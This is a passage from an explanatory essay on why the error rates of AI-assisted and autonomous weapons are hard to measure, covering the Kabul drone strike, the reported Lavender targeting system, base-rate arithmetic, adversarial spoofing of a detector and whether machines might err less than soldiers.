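A bank can test its loan system on a random sample of cases with known answers, but an army often has no reliable answers to compare with. In August 2021, an American drone strike in Kabul killed ten civilians, seven of them children. The military at first defended the strike and admitted the mistake about three weeks later, after journalists investigated. Without that investigation, the military might still count the strike as a success.

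Larger death tolls are disputed just as seriously. The American-led coalition against Islamic State acknowledged about 1,400 civilian deaths in Iraq and Syria, while the monitoring group Airwars estimated at least 8,000. When estimates of the deaths caused by human decisions differ by a factor of nearly six, nobody can say whether a machine would cause fewer.

People also disagree about what counts as an error. A strike on a real enemy fighter can still be unlawful if the attacker expects it to kill too many civilians for the military advantage it brings. Two lawyers may judge the same strike differently, so a test of an AI system has no undisputed set of correct answers.

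In 2024, *+972 Magazine*, citing six Israeli intelligence officers, reported that the Israeli army had used a system called Lavender to mark as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. The officers said the army approved its use after checking several hundred cases by hand and finding an error rate of about one in ten. They said they often spent about 20 seconds on each person before authorising a strike. Israel's military disputes this. It says it uses no AI system to identify militants and that Lavender is a database for cross-checking intelligence.

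If the report is accurate, the system wrongly identified up to 3,700 of the people it marked. That figure covers only mistakes about membership of an armed group and excludes relatives and neighbours who died in strikes on people the system had identified correctly.

Indiscriminate use of such software is especially dangerous because few of the people it screens are fighters. Suppose that 50 of every 1,000 adults in a town are fighters, and that a system classifies 99% of both fighters and civilians correctly. It marks about 59 people as fighters, and nine or ten of them are civilians. So with an error rate of 1%, about one in six of the people marked is a civilian. With an error rate of 10%, it would be about two in three, as with the bank's refusals.

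An enemy can also cause a system that tested well to fail. In *Four Battlegrounds*, Paul Scharre describes how US Marines tried to get past a detection system that engineers had trained on Marines walking around. Two somersaulted towards it, two hid under a cardboard box and one dressed as a fir tree. It detected none of the eight who took part. Borrowers may also learn how to fool a bank's software, but they rarely have soldiers' motives or resources. Once an enemy finds a trick that works, it can keep using it, so a weapon's error rate can rise suddenly.

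Finally, most weapons fire too rarely in combat to produce enough data to measure their error rates. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot missile batteries, which can operate largely automatically, fired at roughly a dozen targets. Two were friendly aircraft, and three airmen died. With so few firings, the true error rate could be anywhere from about 2% to 50%. Rabanser and colleagues would accept no less than 99.9% accuracy for high-stakes autonomy, and showing that would take about 3,000 firings in a row without an error. Armies can run thousands of trials on a test range or in a simulation, but only against tricks the testers have thought of.

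### Whether machines might err less than soldiers

The best argument for autonomous weapons is that soldiers also kill the wrong people. The roboticist Ronald Arkin argues that a machine could do better because it feels no anger or fear and doesn't have to shoot first to protect itself. It could hold fire until the target was confirmed, even if the enemy destroyed it first.

There is good evidence that human judgment and restraint fail in war. In 1988, the crew of the American warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner and killed all 290 people on board. Crew members had reported that the plane was descending towards them, but the ship's computer showed it climbing. In a US Army survey in Iraq in 2006, about one in ten soldiers and Marines admitted to hitting or kicking a civilian, or damaging property, when it wasn't necessary. Those with high anger were nearly twice as likely to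 have mistreated civilians. The one-in-ten figure is a share of troops, not of decisions, so it isn't directly comparable with a weapon's error rate.

There is little evidence that autonomous weapons make fewer mistakes than soldiers. No army has published a comparison of the two under the same conditions, like the one Waymo has published for its taxis and human drivers. The *Vincennes* case also supports a different solution, because the ship's computer had the right information but the crew didn't use it. A machine that warns soldiers before they fire could prevent some of their mistakes without making any decisions itself.

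A lower error rate might not save lives overall, either. If autonomous weapons made half as many errors per strike but were so cheap and safe to use that an army launched three times as many strikes, the number of errors would rise by 50%.

The case for autonomy is strongest where civilians are unlikely to be present and people are too slow to respond. Since around 1980, warships have carried guns that can shoot down incoming missiles automatically. A missile is much easier to recognise than a fighter in civilian clothes, and a crew that had to approve every shot might die before it could fire. But the Patriot air defence system has mistaken a friendly plane for a missile, so the operating limits for such systems have to keep friendly planes out of the area or let the crew stop the system from firing.
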